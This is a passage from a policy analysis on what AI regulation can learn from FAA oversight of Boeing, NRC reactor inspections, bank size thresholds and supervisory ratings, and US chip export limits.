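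The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX jets a month. A production cap costs a company more the longer it lasts, so Boeing had a strong financial reason to improve its factories. The FAA started to ease the limit in 2025 and had raised it to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

### How Boeing regained some authority

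Boeing had also lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for its own finished aircraft. The FAA took over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These are the main ways in which it restricted Boeing because of its record:

| Restriction | Reason | Start | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights by the 737 MAX | Two crashes | March 2019 | Lifted in November 2020 |
| FAA issues all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | Two crashes | 2019 | Shared from September 2025, returned to Boeing in July 2026 |
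| FAA issues all airworthiness certificates for the 787 | Poor production quality | 2022 | Shared from September 2025, returned to Boeing in July 2026 |
| Cap on 737 MAX production | Door-plug accident | Early 2024 | Raised in steps from 2025, still in force in summer 2026 |

Boeing needed about seven years to regain full authority over certificates for the MAX and about four for the 787. The FAA imposed restrictions much faster, but nine days after the first crash it only ordered changes to the instructions for pilots. It grounded the MAX more than four months later, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

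A test based on accidents could not have restricted Boeing before the first crash. Boeing's survey of its delegates would have given a warning about two years earlier, but the House committee obtained it from a whistleblower. A regulator that wants to act before a disaster needs access to such evidence. It also has to protect the people who provide it, because delegates who fear punishment may not answer the next survey honestly.

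Taking away Boeing's final sign-off did not address the main cause of the crashes. MCAS matched the approved design on every MAX that had it, so it would have passed a final check. But the approved design also included a warning to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and Boeing had delivered most of the fleet with that warning broken. A delegate knew this and did not tell the FAA, which gave the agency a good reason to stop relying on Boeing's final checks.

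Before letting Boeing issue certificates again, the FAA tested the company's judgement. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors took weekly turns issuing the certificates, and the FAA found that both reached similar results. The FAA also spent eight months reviewing Boeing's production and quality systems, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Comparing results is better evidence of Boeing's judgement than a written promise, although Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching.

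FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the change would let government inspectors focus on finding defects earlier in production. That could make better use of their time, since a fault is often easier to see before other parts cover it. The FAA will still have to notice if Boeing's final checks get worse now that the FAA and Boeing no longer alternate weeks.

The 2020 Act also gave Boeing two years to certify its remaining MAX versions without a modern system that helps pilots prioritise cockpit alerts. Boeing missed the deadline, and in 2022 Congress exempted those versions on the condition that the MAX fleet get other safety improvements. The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this triggered new safety requirements across the fleet.

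## Nuclear plant licences and inspection by past performance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors, examines both the reactor and the company that wants to run it before granting a licence. It then rates every operating reactor each quarter and follows a published table under which a worse rating brings more inspections. The FAA, by contrast, took authority away from Boeing and gave it back through a series of separate decisions.

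### Licences for the plant and its operators

Before it licenses a reactor, the NRC reviews the design and the site, including hazards such as earthquakes and floods. It also examines whether the applicant has the technical skill and the money to run the plant safely. An applicant therefore has to pass both a system-based test and a developer-based one.

The people who operate the reactor controls also need licences, which require passing a written exam and an operating test. None of the AI laws and bills described earlier licenses individual engineers.

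A company can lose permission to operate because of how its staff behave. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had, in its 28-year history, ordered only one operating plant to shut down. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where control room staff were sleeping on duty in 1987.

A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC has been granting 20-year extensions. An initial review can't show how well a company will run the plant decades later, so the NRC also needs to keep checking.

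### Four colours and five columns

That check is the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in April 2000. The previous system rated each reactor only about once every two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, and critics of that system thought it inconsistent and subjective.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Reactor Oversight Process divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones: events that could upset a reactor, the systems that respond to them, the barriers that hold in radiation, emergency planning, workers' exposure to radiation, the public's exposure, and security. Each quarter, companies report performance indicators in these areas, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC checks the figures and adds its inspectors' findings.

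Each indicator and finding gets a colour. In NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), green means very low safety significance, white low, yellow moderate and red high. For an inspection finding, the colour depends on how much the problem reduced the plant's margin of safety. A table called the Action Matrix then turns the colours into a column for each reactor. These were the NRC's main criteria in its October 2024 manual:

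| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Carries out the full baseline inspections |
| 2 | One or two whites in the same broad area | Adds an inspection of how the company explained and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One yellow, or three whites at once in the same broad area | Adds a wider inspection and may ask for an assessment of safety culture |
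| 4 | One red, several yellows, or repeated or multiple serious weaknesses | Adds a much deeper inspection, examines safety culture and may order a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will operate safely | Orders a shutdown |

Salem 2, a reactor in New Jersey, moved from column 1 to column 2 because of a white indicator from the second quarter of 2016. The indicator concerned events that could upset the reactor. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* shows that Salem 2 then faced a supplemental inspection as well as the baseline inspection. Under the rules, the company had to find the cause and plan a correction, and inspectors then reviewed its work. Salem 1, at the same site, stayed in column 1 and got only the baseline inspection.

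A company can't avoid the extra inspection by waiting for a poor indicator to improve. If the indicator returns to green before the inspection is complete, the NRC can issue a finding of the original colour, which keeps the reactor in the worse column.

A good record spares a company extra inspections, but even a reactor with a perfect record gets every baseline inspection. In early 2026, baseline inspections took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, or roughly one person's working year. The NRC also stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. The FDA's plan for medical software would have relaxed oversight further by letting the most trusted companies release some products without review.

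### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the radioactive cooling water there, and the lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had broken and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

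Davis-Besse had received only green ratings since the new process began. Before that, the NRC had consistently considered its owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. Yet the corrosion had gone on for at least four years.

There were many warning signs. After a repair in 1999, the plant was still losing cooling water, which contains boric acid, through unidentified leaks at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, compared with about 0.06 before mid-1998. The increase did not alarm the NRC's staff because the limit was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the hole was only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

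The leaking acid also collected on the plant's air coolers. Workers seldom had to clean the coolers before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. A FirstEnergy official recalled showing a resident inspector photographs of rust and acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time.

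FirstEnergy's good reputation made these signs easier to miss. The NRC's regional office gave much less attention to plants it considered good performers and sent its limited staff to troubled ones. The new process also restricted inspection reports to problems of more than minor significance, so the reports stopped mentioning the leaks. Inspectors could not go beyond the baseline without a finding worse than green, according to a comment in the working notes of NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), but they might have needed the extra inspection to make such a finding.

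By late 2001, cracked tubes in the lids of similar reactors had given the NRC a different reason to worry. It asked the reactors' owners to inspect the tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February.

The NRC estimated the added risk of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 a year, more than five times the level at which its guidance would normally rule out a licence change. Officials defended the delay on the grounds that it lasted only seven weeks. They also believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and they couldn't get that proof while the reactor was running.

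Davis-Besse was one plant among about 65, so it doesn't show that the ratings were usually wrong. But a green rating only meant that inspectors had found nothing serious and the plant's measured performance had stayed within the NRC's limits. The NRC didn't directly assess safety culture in its ratings or inspections, and FirstEnergy had been putting production ahead of repairs.

### What the NRC changed afterwards

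The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. It let Davis-Besse restart in 2004 but continued extra inspections until 2009, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. That was about seven years after the discovery, roughly as long as Boeing waited to regain full authority over certificates for the 737 MAX. The NRC also fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, its largest fine ever. The shutdown and repairs cost the company about $640 million, so they were probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

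In 2004 GAO urged the NRC to look for early signs that a company was becoming less careful. The NRC refused, arguing that this would amount to managing the plant. It has since partly adopted GAO's position, and now expects an outside assessment of safety culture at any plant in column 4. Such an assessment would have come too late at Davis-Besse, which had only green ratings until workers found the hole.

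The NRC also looks for a pattern if a plant has at least 20 findings related to human performance in a year, or 12 related to how it identifies and fixes problems. Most findings are green, so the count could give an earlier warning of a weakness that the colours don't show, but only if inspectors keep recording minor problems.

### Fewer inspections since 2025

Congress, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and President Trump, in an executive order signed in May 2025, told the NRC to make oversight more efficient. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. That change, combined with others made in 2025 and changes to security inspections, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. If the cut applied evenly across sites, a site that had 2,012 hours would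 now get about 1,250.

The staff justified the cut mainly by the industry's improved record. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) includes these figures for all US reactors:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Events or faults that could have led towards an accident | About 60% fewer a year over 25 years |
| Unplanned shutdowns | About half as many a year since 2020 as in 2000–2004 |
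| Inspection findings worse than green | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
| Indicators worse than green | 86% fewer a year in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

The fall in shutdowns is good evidence because it doesn't depend on an inspector's judgement. The fall in findings is weaker evidence. Part of it came from new thresholds for security problems, and the number of green findings reached its low in 2020 because the pandemic disrupted inspections. The staff also acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many inspection hours the better record justified.

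A plant's own good record can't reduce its baseline inspections, but the regulator has reduced them for every plant, including any with a serious unnoticed problem, because of the industry's overall record. Fewer inspections will also tend to produce fewer findings, which could make the industry look safer and seem to justify another cut.

Some of the cuts affect the inspections most likely to catch such problems early. The staff wanted to abolish a team inspection of how well companies find and fix their own faults, partly because it had produced no white findings in ten years. Bradley Crowell objected in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the inspection was meant to test a company's system before serious problems arose. The commissioners kept it, but the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) reduces it to once every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope.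 Engineering inspections also went from every year to every three years, although Crowell had called an annual check essential.

Inspectors will also document fewer minor problems. Companies must still correct them, but some will appear only in the companies' own records, so a plant will be less likely to reach the 20 or 12 findings that reveal a pattern. Crowell supported this change but wanted the NRC to monitor its effects closely. He also recalled that before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had paid too much attention to licensing new plants and too little to those already running.

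In May 2026 the NRC (2026) revised the criteria for columns 2, 3 and 4. It also became more lenient on white findings when the company had identified the problem itself, and now follows these up in routine inspections. This gives companies a reason to look for faults and report them, which tests of a company's record often discourage. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that companies will also take over the security drills that the NRC now leads, after a transition that ends by 2028. The NRC will observe the drills.

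Licensing may also change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal in July. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the proposed changes to licensing and oversight would apply to both existing plants and new applicants.

The NRC can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC what level of performance would lead it to restore a requirement. They also questioned whether it had studied the combined effect of changing 47 regulations at once. The first question matters because Davis-Besse's performance did not appear to decline until workers found the hole.

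### The data a record test needs

The NRC can compare reactors because it has watched many similar machines for a long time. *Reactor Performance* (Lochbaum, 2024) lists their ratings for 93 consecutive quarters, which comes to roughly 9,000 ratings for about 100 reactors. If a regulator had rated eight AI developers every quarter over the same period, it would have 744 ratings, and the developers' products would have changed far more than reactors did.

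Minor events are also common enough for the NRC to spot a plant that is doing badly without waiting for a meltdown. American reactors together have dozens of unplanned shutdowns a year. AI developers have minor incidents too, but there is no agreed way to count them, and California's complaint against OpenAI suggests that a count could depend heavily on what a company chooses to disclose.

Resident inspectors reduce this problem because they don't have to rely only on what a company reports. California's AB 1 would similarly place evaluators inside large AI developers. Davis-Besse shows that these evaluators would also need to recognise dangerous signs and be able to report them to someone who would act.

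*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses nuclear licensing as a model for AI because both technologies might cause rare disasters, and a licence lets officials act before one happens. The main weakness of the comparison is that nuclear engineers know which accident they most want to prevent and can trace the failures that would lead to it. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for a general-purpose AI model, whose abilities may surprise even its developer. Estimates are uncertain even for reactors: GAO's consultants thought a proper analysis of the risk estimate for the Davis-Besse reactor would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate was of questionable value.

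This is a stronger objection to licensing AI models in advance than to inspecting their developers. A regulator can require incident reports in a standard form, check them on site, and inspect more often where the same failure keeps happening, without calculating the chance of a disaster. It would still need several years of reports to compare developers fairly.

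## Bank size thresholds and supervisory ratings

US bank regulators already have the kind of data that AI regulators would need years to collect. They supervise more than 8,500 banks and credit unions, which regularly report their finances in a standard form. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, and regulators assess companies more thoroughly under banking law than under any AI law. A bank needs a charter before it can open, takes on more duties as its assets grow, and gets a confidential rating that can limit what it does next.

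### From the charter to the rating

A charter is a bank's licence, which a federal agency or a state can grant. To offer insured deposits, a new bank also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers up to $250,000 each if a bank fails. The FDIC considers the bank's capital, its likely earnings, and the character and fitness of its managers. Because a new bank has no record, the regulators have to judge its plans and people.

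Once the bank is open, its duties depend heavily on its assets, which are mainly loans and securities. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sorts banks with more than $100 billion into four categories, as American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* explains:

| Category | Banks covered |
|---|---|
| I (strictest) | The eight US banks that matter most to the global financial system |
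| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or over $100 billion with more than $75 billion of cross-border activity |
| III | Over $250 billion in assets; also smaller banks with over $75 billion in short-term funding from financial markets, in nonbank businesses, or in commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet |
| IV (generally the least strict) | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets |

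A bank can therefore move up a category because of what it does, even if it hasn't grown.

Examiners also rate every bank under CAMELS, which stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They grade each part from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), then give an overall grade that isn't an average of the others. Most of the parts concern the bank's finances, but the management grade measures its maturity. That grade has covered the board's oversight, pay policies, audits and internal controls, according to Bank Director's *Examiners will dial back on management in ratings revamp*.

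A bank generally needs a supervisory grade of 1 or 2, both overall and for management, to count as "well managed". A banking group that loses this status may be unable to buy other companies or enter new kinds of business until it fixes the problems.

Good supervisory ratings can also reduce oversight. In September 2026, regulators doubled, to $6 billion, the asset limit below which banks can qualify for an on-site examination every 18 months instead of every 12. Gayed (2026) notes in *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not* that a bank below the limit must still qualify on its capital, management, past enforcement actions and ratings. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that up to 188 banks may benefit. The rule considers a bank's record and maturity as well as its size, so a small bank with a bad record gets no relief. Under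 California's SB 53, by contrast, a frontier developer with low revenue gets lighter duties whatever its record.

### Staying below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, imposed additional requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Morgan and Yang (2016) explain in *Fear of $10 Billion* that these banks faced examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, limits on the fees they earn from card payments, and annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a bad recession. Congress removed the stress test requirement for banks near the $10 billion threshold in 2018.

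Economists can use bunching to estimate how much banks dislike such rules. They count the banks of each size, then use the banks far from the threshold to estimate how many there would be near it without the rule. If they expect 8 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and find 14, six banks are probably staying below $10 billion to avoid the rule. There should also be fewer banks than expected just above the threshold, where those six would otherwise have been.

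The width of that gap shows what the rules cost. A bank stays small if:

profit at $10 billion > profit at its preferred size − cost of the rules

Suppose a bank would earn $100 million a year with $10 billion in assets and $105 million at its preferred size of $11 billion. If it stays at $10 billion to avoid the rules that apply above that size, that implies it expects them to cost more than $5 million a year. If banks that would prefer to be slightly larger than $11 billion cross the $10 billion threshold, the cost is probably close to $5 million.

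Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, built a model of this choice and fitted it to US bank data. They estimated that the Dodd-Frank rules cost a $50 billion bank 0.52% of its annual profits, or $4.16 million a year, about the cost of 52 extra compliance officers. They also estimated that the rules reduced bank lending by 0.065% and the output of companies that depend on bank loans by 0.02%.

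These costs are much lower than most estimates from surveys of banks. Banks have a reason to exaggerate the cost of regulation in surveys, but they lose money when they give up growth. Lawmakers should be similarly cautious when AI companies estimate their own compliance costs. The method measures only what the rules cost, not whether they prevent failures.

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds avoided crossing them by increasing their assets and loans more slowly. The study also found that market reactions to news about the law implied higher net costs for banks above the thresholds.

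Many banks that crossed $10 billion did so by buying another bank. They took in deposits more slowly as they approached the threshold, then made acquisitions that carried them well past it. This makes sense because many compliance costs are the same for a bank with $10.1 billion as for one with $15 billion. But a size threshold can therefore encourage mergers, which would be unfortunate in an industry as concentrated as frontier AI.

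The best-known study of bunching concerns French labour law, much of which applies only to companies with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees. They estimated that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Most of the loss therefore depended on how French wages respond, not on bunching alone.

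The bunching is weaker in payroll records than in tax filings, so some of the French companies may also have misreported their size. Better auditing can catch companies that hide their 50th employee, but a regulator would need a different response to companies that avoid hiring one.

An AI law that covered a dozen companies could hardly cause losses as large as those in France. A leading laboratory has little reason to keep its research spending just below $1 billion when its rivals are spending far more. Bunching is more likely among companies for which frontier AI is a sideline, such as a carmaker that could easily postpone one large training run.

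### The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew past the thresholds. Its assets rose from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $100 billion in 2020 and more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

SVB put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December, and the bonds lost value. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

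On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed to raise $2 billion. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March and another $100 billion on 10 March, together about 86% of all deposits. California closed the bank that day. The FDIC later estimated that the failure cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

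The ratings barely changed while the bank quadrupled in size. These are the grades in the Federal Reserve's own review of its supervision:

| Ratings issued | SVB's assets | Management | Liquidity | Market risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year, 2017–2020 | About $50 billion in 2017 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| May 2021 | Over $100 billion in 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| August 2022 | $217 billion in March 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

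SVB failed because of interest-rate losses and a run on its deposits, yet its final grades for market risk and liquidity were both satisfactory. Only the individual grade for management had fallen below satisfactory. At SVB, the maturity test gave a better warning than the financial grades, though only seven months before the bank failed.

### Was the threshold wrong?

Dodd-Frank originally applied stricter standards to all banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised this threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed also raised its own threshold for more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) by at least three years.

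SVB's parent then entered Category IV, the least strict of the four. Without the 2018 law and the rules that followed it, the group would have faced tougher requirements, including on liquidity. In its review, quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Fed said these requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient.

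Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that the 2018 law had nothing to do with SVB's failure. SVB's ordinary public reports already showed that it was probably insolvent once its bonds were counted at market prices, so nobody needed a complex stress test to notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* gives this argument some support. One Dodd-Frank rule from which SVB was exempt limits exposure to a single company, but SVB's problem was its dependence on a whole industry. Another rule, on risk management, did apply to SVB, but the bank reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

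Kupiec is right that the danger was visible, and the threshold didn't hide SVB's losses. But the threshold probably made SVB weaker, because stricter liquidity rules can make a bank hold more cash before anyone notices a problem.

### Was supervision too slow?

The stronger evidence is how supervisors used the powers they had. SVB moved into the more intensive programme in February 2021, two years before it failed. By autumn, the new team had found serious weaknesses and considered rating the parent company's governance as deficient. The Fed decided there wasn't enough support for a downgrade, partly because the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only a few months before. SVB's good record made the warning signs easier to discount, as had happened at Davis-Besse.

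The August 2022 downgrade created a presumption that the Fed would take at least informal enforcement action. Officials started to draft an agreement for SVB to sign but had not finished it when the bank failed.

Supervisors had 31 findings open against SVB when it failed. About a dozen concerned information technology or cybersecurity, and only one directly concerned interest-rate risk. One witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank supervision had come to resemble management consulting and had neglected core financial risks. The inspector general also found that examiners of large banks tended to focus on risk management and its processes, and that they should have looked more closely at how rising rates were affecting SVB's bonds.

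The Fed's internal checks didn't catch the problem either. In 2022, staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised its handling of SVB, which it had been supervising for them.

The threshold also contributed to the delay, so these failures don't fully separate the two explanations. Staff described a "cliff effect" at $100 billion, where SVB suddenly got a new team, new examinations and new rules. Supervisors had avoided preparing for this, partly because senior Fed officials did not want them to apply the stricter standards to banks below the threshold. The hours they spent on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019, even as it grew rapidly.

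The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review warns that staff wrote the review with hindsight and in under seven weeks. The inspector general's report took longer and reached similar conclusions about the transition, which makes those conclusions more reliable.

AI developers can grow even faster than SVB did. The FRONTIER Act would require their size to be recalculated every month, which would identify a large developer on time, but verifiers and officials would still need to learn how the company worked. A lower threshold that triggered preparation without new duties, or one based on how fast spending was growing, would let them start learning earlier.

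### Less weight on management

US regulators have mostly responded to this debate by moving away from judging a bank's processes. In May 2026 they proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). It would give less weight to the management grade and more to financial measures. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the revision would replace subjective judgements of management with measurable factors. Bowman (2026) also argued for focusing supervision on material financial risks.

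Regulators disagreed about the details of the proposal. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould thought it still let examiners count one problem twice, once in a financial grade and again in the management grade. If the management grade only repeats the others, it adds no information. But at SVB, management was the only part graded below satisfactory, and a formula that gave it less weight might have left the overall grade at 2.

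The Fed had already relaxed its separate ratings for large banking groups in November 2025. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) describes that change as part of the same shift. A group can now count as well managed even if one of its three ratings is deficient, provided it is at the milder deficient level. SVB's parent had that combination in August 2022, with acceptable ratings for capital and liquidity and a deficient one for governance. Under the new rule, those ratings would not have disqualified the parent from well-managed status, though the bank's CAMELS grades could still have restricted it.

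Supporters of the change can reply that better examination of SVB's bonds would have been more useful than another finding about its governance. They are probably right about SVB, because a bank's financial figures show danger fairly directly. AI developers have no equivalent of a bond portfolio that anyone can value at market prices, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on judging management than a bank regulator does.

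### Thresholds that keep pace with the economy

The dollar thresholds are also likely to rise. Bowman argues that a small bank that only grows with the economy eventually faces rules meant for much larger banks. In January 2026 she suggested tying the thresholds to nominal GDP, which includes inflation. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that this would raise the thresholds between the Fed's categories by 41.8%. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, and the $250 billion threshold about $355 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and two, Synchrony and Flagstar, would fall below the large-bank threshold.

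On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Fed was preparing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Congress itself would have to change the thresholds written into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TIER Act of 2025* (2025), which would index many of them, passed committee in February 2026.

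Indexing prevents a threshold from becoming stricter by accident, but it doesn't show whether the original number was right. A $142 billion threshold would again have delayed intensive supervision of SVB, while the bank was growing fastest. An index based on GDP would quickly become irrelevant for AI, because AI spending has been growing much faster than the economy.

### Regulating firms or activities

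Banking rules also leave out companies that do similar work without being banks. Banks made about 60% of US mortgages in 2008 but around 35% in 2023, and other lenders made the rest. Regulators could write rules for mortgage lending that apply to every lender, or they could supervise the largest nonbank lenders as companies.

The Bank for International Settlements paper that defines the two approaches favours rules for the whole firm when the danger comes from a combination of activities. At SVB, for example, taking deposits and buying government bonds were each ordinary business, but funding long-term bonds with deposits that customers could withdraw at once was dangerous. Fernando Restoy, writing for the same institution in 2021, argued that large technology companies in finance also need rules for the whole company, because activity rules alone don't address the risks to competition and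 stability that come from combining their services.

US policy on supervising nonbank companies has changed several times. Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of senior regulators that can place a nonbank company under the Fed's supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. In 2013 and 2014 the council designated GE Capital and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife.

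MetLife sued and won in 2016. A federal judge found that the council had broken its own guidance by assuming MetLife would fall into financial distress, without assessing how likely that was. The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three companies as well.

In 2019 the council decided to address risky activities first and designate companies only as a last resort. It dropped that order of priority in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed replacing the 2023 guidance, largely by restoring the 2019 approach (FSOC, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, explains that under the proposal the council would again have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into serious trouble. In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise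 expects this to make designation slower and rarer.

A fixed threshold avoids most of these arguments because whether a company has $100 billion in assets is a clear factual question. A law that let officials pick out individual AI developers as dangerous could cover a small company that fell below every size threshold, but the company might sue, as MetLife did. If the court then asked how likely the developer was to cause a catastrophe, officials would have much less data than the council had for an insurer.

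## Chip export limits and government lists of companies

US officials also judge companies when they control exports and buy for the military, and they often explain their decisions less than a bank regulator must. The export rules restrict AI chips by technical performance as well. Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, complied with the first technical limit in a way that defeated most of its purpose.

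### The A800 and H800

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, so training speed depends on how fast each chip does arithmetic and how fast it passes results to the others. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, set a limit for each of these two speeds. A chip that reached both limits needed a licence for export to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the communication limit was 600 gigabytes a second and the bureau would normally refuse a licence.

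The arithmetic limit was a score of 4,800. A chip's score is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Because a chip had to reach both limits, Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering only one of the figures. It announced the A800 about a month after the rule, and the H800 followed in 2023:

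| Chip | Arithmetic score | Communication speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The A800 exchanges data with other chips at two-thirds the speed of the A100, and the H800 at less than half the speed of the H100. Both kept their full speed at 16-bit arithmetic, the kind that matters most for AI. Slower links leave chips idle for longer, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau believed that Nvidia's redesigned chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

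### A new measure in 2023

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the communication limit and kept the score of 4,800, which was enough to cover the A800 and H800. A buyer might then have replaced one large chip with several small ones. To prevent this, the bureau added a limit on performance density, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains:

performance density = arithmetic score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

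The strictest controls now apply to any data-centre chip that scores at least 4,800, or that scores at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. Half an A100 would score 2,496 but have the same density, so it would still need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248 and avoid these controls, but to match one A100 the buyer would need four of them and a way to connect them.

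A second band covers somewhat weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily reports that it starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Dropping the communication limit brought some powerful gaming chips under the rule, because they also score above 4,800. The bureau therefore exempted certain chips not meant for data centres, the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. The exemption depends partly on how the maker designs and markets the chip, so the seller's own description matters, as it does under the EU AI Act.

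Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds for the second band. This time the limit did reduce performance, since the H20 does only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic. But its memory is very fast, which makes it good at running trained models, an ability that neither the score nor the density measures. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

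The 2023 rule also included a more flexible safeguard for chips below the new limits. According to an article on Mondaq, these chips could fall into a "gray zone" and require advance notice to the government if they went against the rule's original intention. This notice lets officials examine a redesigned chip before it ships. They had no such warning in 2022 and took a year to respond to a product that Nvidia had announced in a month.

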